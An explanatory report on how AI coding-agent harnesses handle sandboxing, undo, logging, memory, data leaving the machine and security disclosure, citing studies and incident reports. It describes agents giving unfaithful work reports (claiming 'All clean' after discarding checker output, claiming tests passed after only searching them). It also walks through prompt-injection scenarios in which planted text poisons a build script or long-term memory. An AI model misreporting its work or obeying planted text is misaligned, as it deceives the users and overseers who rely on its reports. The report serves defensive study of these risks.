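| Pushing unfinished code or wiping a remote database | Yes | Both need the network |
| Deleting uncommitted work in the project | No | The agent needs to edit those files |
| Weakening a test so that broken code passes | No | The edit is inside the project |
| Reading a password and passing it to the model service | No | The harness sends command output to the model |
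| Writing harmful code that someone runs later | No | The sandbox restricts the agent's commands, not later uses of the files |

The last row is easy to overlook. An agent misled by planted text could add a harmful line to the project's build script, and the sandbox would allow the edit. If the developer later builds the project from an ordinary terminal, that line runs with the developer's full access to files and the network. To prevent this, someone has to review the change before the build or run the build in an isolated environment too.

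A sandbox also restricts only what runs inside it. MCP servers may run outside it, and a user can approve a command that does the same. Project configuration may even run before the sandbox starts, as the Gemini CLI flaw of April 2026 showed.

### Pi's case against a partial sandbox

Pi's developers left out a sandbox on purpose. In July documentation quoted by Barbaste and colleagues, the developers wrote that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". A user who believes the agent is contained may give it more credentials or stop checking its work, and could end up worse off than someone who knows there is no protection.

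The October version of Pi's security guide doesn't include that sentence, but it still recommends isolating the whole program. It is also possible to isolate only the built-in tools, but Pi warns that this leaves the main program and other extensions unrestricted.

Gemini CLI gives this argument some support. A user on macOS could reasonably assume that turning on the sandbox protects private keys, but the default profile doesn't protect them. The argument is weaker against Codex, where the operating system enforces the limits and the harness asks the user before a command goes outside them. The argument also assumes that users with a sandbox take more risks, and Pi's guide offers no evidence of this.

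The main reply is that a partial limit still reduces damage. This fits OpenAI's account of the July deletions, in which full access was the most common setting. Apache Magpie's *RFC AI 0002*, a proposal for Apache projects that handle sensitive material, combines several incomplete measures, including a cleaned environment, a filesystem sandbox and permission rules.

Full isolation can also be impractical. In the blog post *A Pi setup with permission, sandbox, and auto-review*, Pi user ptgamr notes that a container becomes awkward when the project depends on Docker or other services on the main system. Without an alternative, developers in that position may run Pi with no limits.

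A partial sandbox is therefore worth having if the harness states clearly what it does not block. For unfamiliar or hostile projects, it is still better to follow Pi's advice and isolate the whole program.

### Does a sandbox reduce approval prompts?

OpenAI claims that its sandbox reduces approval fatigue because routine commands can run without a prompt. In the earlier sample from OpenAI's own staff, about 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The sample doesn't show how many prompts the same work would have produced without the sandbox.

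Zhong and colleagues counted approval prompts in 112 tasks, each involving a single file operation such as copying or deleting. A program stood in for the user and approved every request, choosing "don't ask again" where possible.

| Harness | Prompts per task, inside the project | Prompts per task, outside the project | Prompts per task, all tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 100% |
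| Claude Code | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 98% |
| Gemini CLI | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 75% |

The overall figures include tasks with links to other folders. Codex asked about nothing inside the project, as its design intends. But the harnesses used different models and permission rules, so the gap doesn't measure the sandbox's effect alone. A fairer test would run the same harness with its sandbox on and off.

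Codex also needed 1.8 tool calls per task, compared with 1.0 for Claude Code, because it often tried a command inside the sandbox, failed, and ran it again outside.

Sandboxes can also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues attribute 41 of their reports to sandboxes that didn't suit the task, including ones that blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. Some users get so many requests to rerun commands outside the sandbox that they turn it off.

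Users can also have trouble telling from those requests that a command is harmful. In a separate set of 11 tasks, the researchers gave agents ordinary-looking commands that secretly damaged project files. Codex's sandbox blocked each command at first, and Codex then asked the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. The request showed the command but not the damage it would do, so the user had little basis for refusing.

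When Gemini CLI's sandbox blocks a command, the tool can prompt the user to approve the particular folder or network access the command needs, and the approval covers only that run. Codex users can instead add writable folders in advance. The configuration OpenAI uses internally adds a whole development folder, which avoids many prompts but presumably lets an agent working on one project damage another.

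### Checkpoints and undo

Users can reverse many mistakes with Git if they happen inside a project. OpenAI advises users to start with no uncommitted changes and commit often. But Git covers only the files a project tracks, and projects often leave out password files and large data files. In a harness without a sandbox, the agent can also delete the Git history.

According to Barbaste and colleagues, OpenCode keeps a shadow repository for each project, a second Git history stored separately from the developer's own. It saves snapshots of the files before the model starts responding and at the beginning and end of each step. Users can then restore both the files and the conversation to an earlier point. Because OpenCode has no sandbox, a command could still damage files outside the project or delete the shadow repository.

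Mistral Vibe creates a checkpoint for each message the user sends. The user can go back to an earlier message, choose whether to restore the files, and continue in a new session. These checkpoints are less detailed than OpenCode's, since a single message can lead to hundreds of tool calls. If the agent does an hour of good work and then makes one bad edit, restoring the files to their state at the last message loses both.

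Going back in a conversation doesn't always restore files. Pi lets users return to any earlier point in a session and try a different approach, but the files on disk stay as the agent left them. A user who expects a full undo could continue from the earlier point with files the agent has since damaged.

### A filesystem that holds changes back

The filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes away from the real files until the user accepts them. It works like this:

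1. The agent runs its commands on top of YoloFS, which shows it the whole disk as usual.
2. When a command changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the changed version.
3. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
4. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in case going back was the mistake.
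5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

Holding back an agent's changes doesn't stop it from reading secrets, so YoloFS can pause a command and ask the user before the command opens a protected file. The request shows the file and the program trying to open it, which is easier to judge than a long command. YoloFS refuses access if the user doesn't answer in time.

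The researchers tested Claude Code on the same 11 tasks with hidden damage. One task used a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks and stopped to ask the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and restored the files in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted harmful changes that looked like part of the job, such as a deployment script deleting the source code after copying it.

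YoloFS still held those three sets of changes for review, so the original files were intact. But the user would have had to notice what the agent missed, and the study didn't test whether people do. The projects were also only 10 to 41 lines long, which makes an unexpected deletion easier to spot.

On the 112 routine tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS completed 99% and needed 0.4 prompts per task, down from 0.9 without it. In a test with a large file, reading and writing were at most 2% slower than on the ordinary filesystem. The researchers connected YoloFS to Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Its code is public, but it runs only on Linux.

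### What undo cannot reverse

Restoring a file doesn't retrieve copies that have left the computer. After a leak, the user has to cancel the exposed password or key and check whether anyone used it. Private documents and unpublished code can't be replaced in the same way. Alderson warns in *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think* that a secret may also end up in the agent's logs, even if the agent is perfectly sandboxed.

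Local checkpoints don't cover remote systems. A developer can reverse a pushed commit, but an automatic deployment may already have used it. An operator can restore a deleted database only if they have a backup, and withdrawing a faulty package doesn't remove it from computers where it is already installed. Even strong isolation on the developer's machine doesn't protect these systems if the agent can log in to them.

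Users therefore have to limit remote access before the agent starts. Pi recommends credentials that cover only the task and expire soon. OpenAI requires the sandbox for its own use of Codex. Its network policy allows expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar one.

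## Can users see and reconstruct what the agent did?

Before users can undo damage, they have to find out what the agent changed. A session log (the stored record of messages, tool calls and results from one run) shows its past actions. Users may also have other questions that need different evidence. An approval prompt describes the agent's next action, the model's messages give its stated reasons for what it did, and a record of network traffic shows what data left the machine.

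An agent's public source code does not show what the agent did in a particular run. A developer who lost a file during a session needs the records of that session.

### What the logs record, and who can change them

The table compares three designs that Barbaste and colleagues found in the July 2026 source code. The last column follows from where each harness runs its commands.

| Harness | Record | What compaction does to the record | Who can alter or delete it |
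|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | One file per event, with known secrets removed | Adds an event; earlier ones stay | The user, and the agent's commands unless they run in a container or on another machine |
| Pi | A file that Pi only adds to, including abandoned branches of the conversation | Adds a summary; earlier entries stay | The user, and any command the agent runs |
| Hermes | A database of sessions | Closes the session and opens a new one linked to it | The user, and the agent's commands when they run locally |

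Pi itself only appends to its log file, which Barbaste and colleagues describe as a complete audit trail. But the commands Pi runs have the user's full rights, so a mistaken deletion in the home folder could also delete the log. Hermes has no append-only audit log, which the study lists as a notable absence. According to OpenAI, Codex keeps its logs in the user's home folder, where the default sandbox normally protects them from the agent's commands.

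Session logs contain each command and its printed output, but a command can do things it doesn't print. For example, a test run may report twelve passes and also delete a data file. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes an open-source research assistant, argues that the only way to see what a command did is to compare the folder before and after it ran.

OpenCode's snapshots allow this comparison for project files. But if the model requested several commands in one step, the snapshots can't show which command made the change. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) mentions AgentLens, a research harness that similarly tracks changes by step.

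The K-Dense assistant also keeps a hash-chained notebook, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so editing an old entry breaks the chain. This makes tampering visible but doesn't prevent it, and if a command deletes the whole file, there is no chain left to check. The assistant's log of tool calls is in the project folder, where even a sandboxed agent can usually write, so users would need to store a copy elsewhere.

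### What drops out of view

After compaction, the model works from a summary of the earlier conversation, but OpenHands, Pi and Hermes keep the full history on disk, so a user can look up messages the model no longer has. The agent may still answer questions about its earlier work from the summary, which could make its answers wrong.

Work done by sub-agents is also harder to see. In OpenCode and Hermes, a sub-agent returns only its final answer or a summary to the main agent, so someone reading the main conversation doesn't see the steps it took. OpenCode saves those steps in a separate session linked to the parent, and OpenHands and Mistral Vibe also keep separate records. Pi's example extension for sub-agents turns session saving off, so the parent can read a sub-agent's output to track progress and cost, but the sub-agent leaves no log of its own.

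Work that continues across sessions is hard to trace unless the harness records the connection. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) analysed 45 real sessions and found 24 pairs linked by shared content. Pairing sessions that ran within ten minutes of each other recovered only six of those pairs. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a common log format that includes the parent session, the agent's version and any commits the session produced.

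The agent can also shorten a command's output before anyone sees it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a code checker and kept only the lines containing "Checked". The remaining line showed that the checker had examined 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. Even a complete session log would have lacked the rest of the checker's output, because the command had already discarded it.

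*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a reader can learn from different records of an agent's work. The researchers had agents work on 37 faults in public projects and generated 4,799 questions about what happened as they worked. A language model then answered the questions from each record.

| What the reader sees | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports to the user | 52.0% |
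| The full terminal text | 73.6% |
| The full record of the run | 92.7% |

The full record was bound to score best because the questions came from it, and some questions covered details a supervisor wouldn't need. But the reports still scored 36 points lower than the full record on questions that two models both judged relevant to supervision. In one case, the agent noticed that a password change could cause a server error for sites with certain custom user models, but left this out of its reports. In a smaller test with Pi, the reports scored 55% and the full record 94%.

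When the researchers asked the agents the same kinds of question directly during the work, the agents scored 93.6%. Before closing a session, a user can therefore learn much more by asking specific questions, such as which tests failed and what risks remain, than by reading the closing message.

### Do agents' accounts match their actions?

An agent's closing report is too short to cover most of its actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real sessions with a median of 59 actions. The closing reports contained a median of four claims and mentioned about one action in eleven. These omissions would matter less if users could rely on the claims that are included.

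Users often can't see or reconstruct what the agent did. Yang and colleagues checked 435 agent reports against the session records, and 162 of them (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. Some of these claims may have been true. For example, an agent might say a fix works after running a test too narrow to prove it.

The researchers also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to the wrong repository. The report was more convincing because the agent really had passed the tests and pushed the changes.

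Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a session in which the agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files. They also found that when agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to follow the order of the plan more closely than the order of the actual work. A user who checks a report against the plan could therefore be falsely reassured. They calculated that 35% of claims were unsupported but drew no conclusion from it, because the model's judgments of the claims matched a human's on only 56% of a sample.

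Both studies use SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions. In the version Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, 83% of the sessions came from Claude Code, 11% from OpenCode, 4% from Codex and 1% from Gemini CLI. The results are strong evidence that the problem is common, but they don't give reliable rates for individual open-source tools.

An agent's admission of failure may be more reliable than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents can build and improve other agents. Nine of the agents' reports contradicted the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure contradicted the records.

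Software can help check for unfaithful claims if it has the session record. Yang and colleagues built a detector that found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its warnings were correct. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its warnings were correct. The researchers measured accuracy against their own labels, so an independent test could produce lower scores.

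Stated reasons are harder to check than stated actions, because no log records why a model made a particular tool call. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier research in which models' stated reasoning differed from how they reached their answers. Stated reasoning is also often missing, as only 11.5% of the sessions they studied included any of the model's thinking text, with a median length of 40 characters.

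*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing observations, such as test results, separately from the model's interpretation of them. It also recommends saving the information the agent had at each decision. A reviewer can then check whether the agent's stated reason is consistent with what it had read, although consistency doesn't prove that the stated reason caused the decision.

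### Who writes the agent's long-term memory?

Some harnesses save information from one session and add it to the prompt in later ones, so false information can persist after the session that produced it.

Codex's memory feature is off by default, according to *Codex CLI Memories* (2026), an independent guide from May. If the user turns it on, a model extracts information worth keeping after a session has been idle for six hours. Barbaste and colleagues report that a sandboxed sub-agent then merges this information into the stored files without network access or user approval. The harness removes secrets and compares each new version with the old one.

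Users can read the memory files, which include supporting evidence from earlier sessions. OpenAI's *Memories* advises against relying on hand edits to control them and describes a command that excludes a session from memory. An optional feature builds memories from screen captures. OpenAI's *Chronicle* tells users to pause this feature before meetings or when sensitive material is on the screen.

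Gemini CLI gives the user more control. A sub-agent reads finished sessions and puts proposed changes in an inbox, and they take effect only if the user accepts them. Barbaste and colleagues found no other harness with such an inbox. However, the model can also bypass the inbox by editing GEMINI.md or a private memory file with its ordinary editing tools. In a mode that approves edits automatically, the user might not notice those edits.

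Suppose an agent reads a planted note that describes a project's backup folder as disposable, and the harness saves this to memory as a fact. A week later, the user asks for help freeing disk space. The harness adds the memory to the prompt, and the agent requests permission to delete the backups. The note may be gone by then, and the request looks like ordinary cleanup. Permission rules and the sandbox still apply, but the user may have no reason to refuse.

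By default, Codex also draws memories from sessions that used web search or MCP servers, which are especially likely to contain a stranger's text, but users can exclude those sessions with a setting. Gemini CLI's inbox would let the user reject the false memory, though it gives little protection to a user who accepts every proposal. Hermes limits its two memory files to 2,200 and 1,375 characters, short enough for a user to read in full.

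### What leaves the machine

The agent sends prompts, including the contents of files it has read, to the model provider. The default provider is Google for Gemini CLI and OpenAI for Codex, while OpenCode users choose their own. Automated reviewers and memory extraction also call models, so parts of a conversation may leave the machine again after the user has finished the task.

Codex also sends OpenAI anonymous usage data by default, such as the model's name, the kind of tool used and whether it succeeded. OpenAI says this data contains no personal information, shell commands or code changes. A single setting turns off this data collection but does not affect the prompts. Codex's feedback command is also enabled by default, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, and users can disable it separately.

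Codex can export more detailed event records to a server the user chooses, in the standard OpenTelemetry format. This export is off by default and omits the text of the user's prompts unless the user includes it. A downloaded project can't redirect the export or the model traffic, because Codex ignores those settings in project configuration files.

Gemini CLI can also produce OpenTelemetry records, but that doesn't show what Google receives by default. Users of Gemini CLI and OpenCode should check their version's data settings before working on confidential code.

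These settings cover only what the harness itself sends. A package installer, a test script or an MCP server can open its own connections, so users also need a firewall or proxy log to get a full account of what left the machine.

### A worked example: who deleted the file?

Suppose a developer discovers that a data file is missing. Git didn't track it, and it was there a week ago. Since then, the developer has run several agent sessions and worked by hand. To find out which process deleted the file and who approved the deletion, the developer needs the following records.

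| Record | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Dated backups or snapshots | Roughly when the file disappeared |
| An operating-system log of file deletions, with process numbers and parent processes | Which program deleted it |
| Session logs, including those of sub-agents, with the time and process number of each command | Which tool call started that program |
| The scripts as they were at the time | Whether the command would have deleted the file |
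| The approval decision for that tool call | Whether a person, a saved rule or an automated reviewer allowed it, or no approval was needed |
| The permission rules and approval mode in force | Why the harness accepted that decision |
| The prompt, instruction files and memories | What the model was responding to |

The operating-system log is the record most likely to be missing, because desktop computers usually log every deletion only if someone has set this up. Even when the log exists, the account name in it may not show whether the agent or the developer deleted the file, since they normally share an account. The account name is more useful with Codex on Windows, which runs sandboxed commands under separate accounts. The parent process can also show whether the deletion started from the harness or from the developer's own terminal.

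Codex's optional export records whether each tool call was approved and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user. If it came from the configuration, the developer still has to find out who added the rule. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests a more detailed entry that links the session, the plan and the tool call to the version of the policy that authorised it.

If only the session log survives, it may contain an explicit command to delete the file, which would be strong evidence. If it shows only a test run at about the right time, another program could have deleted the file, and asking the agent wouldn't establish which one did. The developer would have needed to turn on the other records before the file disappeared and keep copies where the agent couldn't change them, as some employers do with central logging.

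## Does public source code get faults found, fixed and announced?

A flaw in an agent's harness affects everyone who runs that version. Somebody has to find the flaw, a maintainer has to fix it, and users have to learn about the fix and install it. Google claimed at launch that a worldwide community would report bugs and improve Gemini CLI's security. That claim mostly concerns the first two steps.

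The cases from 2026 suggest that public code helps outsiders find flaws and check fixes. They are much weaker evidence that public code makes maintainers fix flaws sooner or announce them.

### The case for public code

An outsider who can read a harness's code can see how a safeguard works and look for where it fails. For example, Adversa AI tested command filters in June 2026 and identified a stronger design in Continue that the other projects could study.

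Public code also lets researchers compare whole products. Barbaste and colleagues examined about four million lines of code across eleven harnesses. Their snapshot of Claude Code was already out of date, since Anthropic was shipping version 2.1.206 by July. They mention a similar study by Rombaut, which covered thirteen open-source agents and had to leave out Claude Code.

After the maintainer of an open-source agent announces a fix, outsiders can read the code change and judge whether it solves the problem. They can also write a fix themselves and submit it to the project. With a closed product, they can test the new version and report what still fails, but they normally can't read the change or propose a better one.

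Outsiders have found serious flaws in Codex. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) credits five researchers from Compass Security with finding one in how Codex processed the details of Git commands. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) credits Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs with another, in how Codex handled configuration files. Either flaw could let an attacker run code if the user opened a malicious folder. Both came from Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for working attacks. Researchers also break closed products at such contests, so these two finds don't prove that public code helped researchers find the flaws.

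### The case against relying on it

Published code may go unreviewed, and even experts can misread it, as Barbaste and colleagues did with Codex's rule language. Until they corrected their account in July, a user who trusted it could have written rules that didn't work.

The July edition also substantially changed three of the April edition's general observations. These changes were not necessarily corrections of errors, because the tools had changed too, and even a correct reading can quickly go out of date.

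Language models have made reviewing code much less work. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites mid-2026 figures from Anthropic, one of whose models had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 findings. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects, who had patched 97 of the flaws, or about 6%.

Some of those reports were probably recent, so the share should rise. The figures also cover open-source software in general, whereas companies with paid staff maintain several of the main coding agents. Still, volunteers and small teams have to read every report to separate real dangers from harmless bugs. The lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said the rate of security reports had doubled within a year. For projects in that position, more people looking for flaws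 won't help much unless someone also has time to fix them.

Attackers can read the code and use the same models. Anthropic's security team reported that one model had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Firefox is open source and the Windows kernel is not, so keeping code secret may offer little protection once a flaw is known.

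Publishing a fix in an open-source project can also reveal the flaw to attackers, who can compare the old and new code. Unless someone announces the flaw, users who don't follow the code get no warning.

### OpenCode's unannounced repair

OpenCode's 2026 flaw was in how it signed in to remote MCP servers. During sign-in, the server supplies a web address, which OpenCode opens in the user's browser. On Windows, OpenCode used a package that passed the address to a command shell without ensuring that the shell would treat all of it as plain text. A malicious server could therefore run code on the user's machine.

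Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the flaw affected versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32. Pillar Security, which found it, rated its severity 9.8 out of 10.

Pillar reported the flaw privately on 29 August, with everything needed to reproduce it. Anomaly acknowledged the report on 25 September but replied that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", the developer's list of attackers and situations that a product should withstand. Anomaly still released a fix on 28 September, in version 1.18.33, without a security advisory or a CVE number. Pillar published its findings on 19 October.

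For those three weeks, anyone could read the repaired code, but users had no official notice that they needed it. Pillar warned that vulnerability scanners would not flag the affected versions, because those tools rely on published records.

The case also only weakly supports the idea that a large community finds flaws quickly. Version 1.0.137 predates a release that researchers were discussing in January 2026, so the flaw had been in public code for at least seven months when Pillar reported it. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* had already described the general weakness, which is that programs that connect to MCP servers can go wrong when they open a browser for sign-in.

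Pillar's review of the repair shows how useful public code can be. Version 1.18.33 added a check on the type of web address, but Pillar said this could not stop the attack by itself because a dangerous address can look like an ordinary one. The crucial change was updating the package that opens the browser. Pillar also recommended that developers stop passing untrusted addresses through a command shell. Other projects with the same weakness can use this advice.

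Anomaly's position has some merit. An MCP server that runs on the user's own computer is a program like any other, and a user who installs a malicious program can't expect OpenCode to contain it. OpenCode's security policy also excludes external MCP servers from what the project promises to protect against.

The argument is weaker for a remote server. Someone who connects to one expects it to supply tools and data, and has not agreed to let it run programs on their computer, which the flaw allowed. Even if Anomaly still considered the attack out of scope, it could have published a short notice telling Windows users to update. It does not appear to have responded publicly to Pillar's report since.

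### An earlier OpenCode flaw

In January, Anomaly had dealt with a more exposed flaw. OpenCode started a web server on the user's machine that required no password, so any website the user visited could run commands there. Security.NL's *Lek in OpenCode laat websites willekeurige code op systeem gebruikers uitvoeren* reports that Vladimir Panteleev, who disclosed the flaw, said the developers had patched it quietly.

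The first fix, in version 1.0.216, restricted which websites could reach the server. OpenCode still started the server without telling the user, and other programs that could connect to it could still run commands. Version 1.1.10 turned the server off by default. Panteleev said several other problems remained, including one that let sites under OpenCode's web domain run code on users' machines.

Security.NL found no mention of the CVE number by OpenCode, but the official US record, NVD's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026), links to an advisory in OpenCode's own repository. Anomaly eventually published a formal notice of that flaw, so it had a way to announce the one it repaired in September.

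### The same outcome at Cursor

Cursor's command-line agent is proprietary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes a flaw in a feature that gives the agent a separate copy of a project to work in. When Cursor prepared the copy, it ran setup commands from a file in the project before asking whether the user trusted the project. The commands ran outside the sandbox even if the user had turned it on.

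Manifold Security reported this on 20 July 2026. On 23 July Cursor released a version that asks for trust first. Six days later Cursor closed the report as "informative", a label for reports with no security impact. It published no advisory and didn't list the version in its July changelog.

Cursor said it closed the report because an attacker would need the victim to download or open a malicious project, and because Manifold had not shown a way around workspace trust. Manifold replied that developers use the product to open projects, and that Cursor had issued a CVE in 2025 for a flaw with the same requirement. The 2025 fix did not prevent the new flaw, which was in a feature Cursor shipped five months later.

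| | OpenCode | Cursor's command-line agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Public | Closed |
| From report to repair | 30 days | 3 days |
| From repair to the finder's publication | 21 days | 18 days |
| Security advisory with the repair | None | None |
| Vendor's reason | Malicious MCP servers are outside the threat model | The victim must open a hostile project, and the report showed no bypass of workspace trust |
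| Known gap after the repair | None reported once the browser package is up to date | Setup commands still run outside the sandbox |

These two cases show that public code does not guarantee an announcement, and that outsiders can find a flaw in closed code and get it repaired quickly. In both, users learned about the danger from whoever found the flaw. Manifold did not need published source code to establish that the sandbox gap remained in the new version and to identify the internal setting responsible.

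These two cases don't establish that closed products get faster repairs. The flaws differed, and moving a setup step behind an existing prompt may have been easier than repairing OpenCode's sign-in. Both cases also made the news partly because the vendor stayed silent, and flaws that maintainers announce in the ordinary way attract less attention. A fair comparison would need many similar flaws, with complete records of when each company received the report and released the repair.

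Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed a plugin flaw in Codex while Google left the same flaw unpatched in Gemini CLI, although both tools are open source.

### When a vendor rejects the report

Vendors of closed tools use the same argument as Anomaly. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* quotes a response about code that runs when a trusted project changes, for example through a malicious pull request. The response stated that protecting against such a change "is outside the threat model of the trust prompt". Whether a vendor treats a report as a security flaw can therefore matter more to users than whether it publishes its code.

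Vendors don't always classify reports consistently. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes attacks that the company Forever Security found on browsers built into coding products. Anthropic declined Forever's 23 July report but accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day. Microsoft also declined Forever's report, citing the workspace trust prompt. Forever's Gal Weizman objected that everyone accepts that prompt.

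By 29 October, three months after the report, OpenAI had neither replied to Forever nor fixed its browser. Cursor never replied either, but it released a fix within three weeks. A researcher who gets no reply can't tell whether the vendor is working on the problem, and has to decide alone when to warn the public.

A vendor can also reject a report and still change the product. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Anthropic responded to Wiz's July report about misleading approval dialogs by saying that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. But from version 2.1.173, Claude Code checks which file a link in the project leads to, and Anthropic added a warning. Amazon and Cursor fixed the same problem and issued CVE numbers, though Cursor left another flaw unannounced that summer.

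### Repairs that don't last

A fix may close one route to a flaw and leave others open. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) reports that the company Sonar found in April that a project's Git settings could run an attacker's code when Claude Code opened the project's folder. Anthropic fixed the flaw, but it returned in June, and a second route was still open on 1 September. Microsoft's code editor VS Code had closed the same type of flaw in 2021.

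Manifold Security reported the problem in seven agents, and vendors marked five of its eight reports as duplicates. Other people had evidently found the same flaws first, including in closed products. This is more evidence that finding flaws isn't always the hard part. It also gives vendors a reason to act quickly, because attackers may find them too.

Each fix can also help an attacker plan the next attack. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Elad Meged, the Novee researcher who attacked Anthropic's workflow three times, says every patch showed him where Anthropic had redrawn the limits of what counted as safe. He didn't consider the fixes "inadequate or lazy". He blamed the practice of paying for each bypass separately, which lets a company treat every report as closed while the underlying design stays the same.

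Making code public does not ensure that anyone checks or tests a repair, but it could help here if outsiders check the repair against the whole design, as Pillar did. A maintainer can also publish an automated test that recreates the old flaw, so that anyone can see if a later version brings it back.

### Why more advisories may be a good sign

It is tempting to count security advisories and conclude that the tool with the fewest is the safest. But the count depends on more than the number of flaws:

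advisories = flaws in the code × share found × share announced

Suppose researchers find 12 of the 20 flaws in one project, and the project announces all 12. In a second project, they find 12 of the 40 flaws, but the project announces only two. The second project then has one-sixth as many advisories even though it has twice as many flaws.

The tracking page *anomalyco opencode Vulnerabilities* listed two CVE records for OpenCode in 2026, with an average severity of 9.1. One covers the web server. The other, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-22813*, concerns a web interface that displayed the model's answers without removing code hidden in them. Version 1.1.10 fixed this flaw. The count leaves out the sign-in flaw because Anomaly did not request a CVE number for it. Requesting one would have kept OpenCode's users better informed.

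Popular tools also attract more researchers, and companies that pay for vulnerability reports receive more of them. A broad threat model also raises the number of advisories, because the project dismisses fewer reports. A project with no advisories may be well built, but it may also be unexamined or fix flaws without announcing them.

No one seems to have published a count of faults that uses the same method for Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Goose, or their average repair times, or totals of security repairs written by outsiders. Individual cases can't fill this gap. For example, Zero Day Initiative's notices list 2 June as the date of both Pwn2Own reports to OpenAI and 10 September as the date of publication. The 100 days between them may overstate the repair time, because OpenAI may have released the repairs well before the notices appeared.

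A useful comparison would record when each flaw was reported, fixed and announced in an advisory, and when most users had installed the new version. It would also count rejected reports and give the reason for each. Maintainers have the first three dates, and the developers of open-source tools could publish them without revealing anything that isn't already visible in the code.

### Getting the repair installed

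A CVE number helps companies find software with known flaws. The US record of OpenCode's web server flaw appeared on 12 January 2026, and GitLab added an entry, *CVE-2026-22812* (2026), to its own advisory database a day later. GitLab's scanner can then warn anyone whose project includes an affected version, so a company with hundreds of developers can find the old copies without asking each person.

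Users can't tell an unannounced fix from any other update. Some postpone updates because a new version may break their work or change their settings, but they might update sooner if they knew the old version was dangerous. OpenCode's chief executive claimed about 13 million monthly users in July 2026, so even a small share who delayed could be many people.

Automatic updates help users who never read advisories. Amazon fixed the misleading dialogs through an automatic update, so most customers didn't have to do anything. But Amazon noted that some companies' network settings block automatic updates, and those customers still needed the advisory.

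Anomaly can reach people quickly when it has their email addresses. On the night of 16 October, someone broke into OpenCode Console, the company's hosted service for sharing access to AI models. Anomaly emailed the affected customers the next morning. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that these customers made up 1.4% of Console users. Developers can install the command-line tool without giving Anomaly an email address, so a public advisory matters more for them.

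No published figures show how many people were still running a vulnerable version of OpenCode when Pillar described the flaw. Users of any of these tools are safer if they install new versions regularly instead of waiting for an advisory. Windows users still on OpenCode 1.18.32 or earlier should update before they sign in to another remote MCP server.

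## How are harmful changes kept out of the code, releases and plugins?

Users who quickly install each new version get fixes sooner, but they also get any harmful changes it contains. These changes can enter through the source code, the system that builds and publishes the program, or a plugin. In release incidents at Amazon in 2025 and Cline in 2026, the attackers had obtained one of the project's credentials, so they did not need a reviewer to approve a contribution.

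### From a pull request to a user's computer

Suppose an outsider writes a fix for an open-source agent. The change normally goes through these steps:

1. The outsider copies the code, edits the copy and opens a pull request. They can't alter the official code themselves.
2. A build server runs the project's automated tests on the change. These show whether existing features still work, but they rarely detect code written to do harm.
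3. A maintainer reads the change and decides whether it belongs in the project.
4. A maintainer merges it into the official code. The code-hosting site checks that this person has the right to do so and, if the project requires it, that somebody else has approved.
5. A build server combines the merged code with the outside packages it needs and produces an installable program. Usually nobody reads the result.
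6. The build server uploads the program to a registry, such as npm for JavaScript packages. The registry mainly checks the uploader's credential.
7. The user's computer downloads the new version, often automatically. The installer can check that the download matches what the registry published, but not whether the project meant to publish it.

Only the tests and the maintainer's review examine what the change does. The later checks mostly verify who is acting, so an attacker with the right credential can pass them.

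### When outsiders send more than maintainers can read

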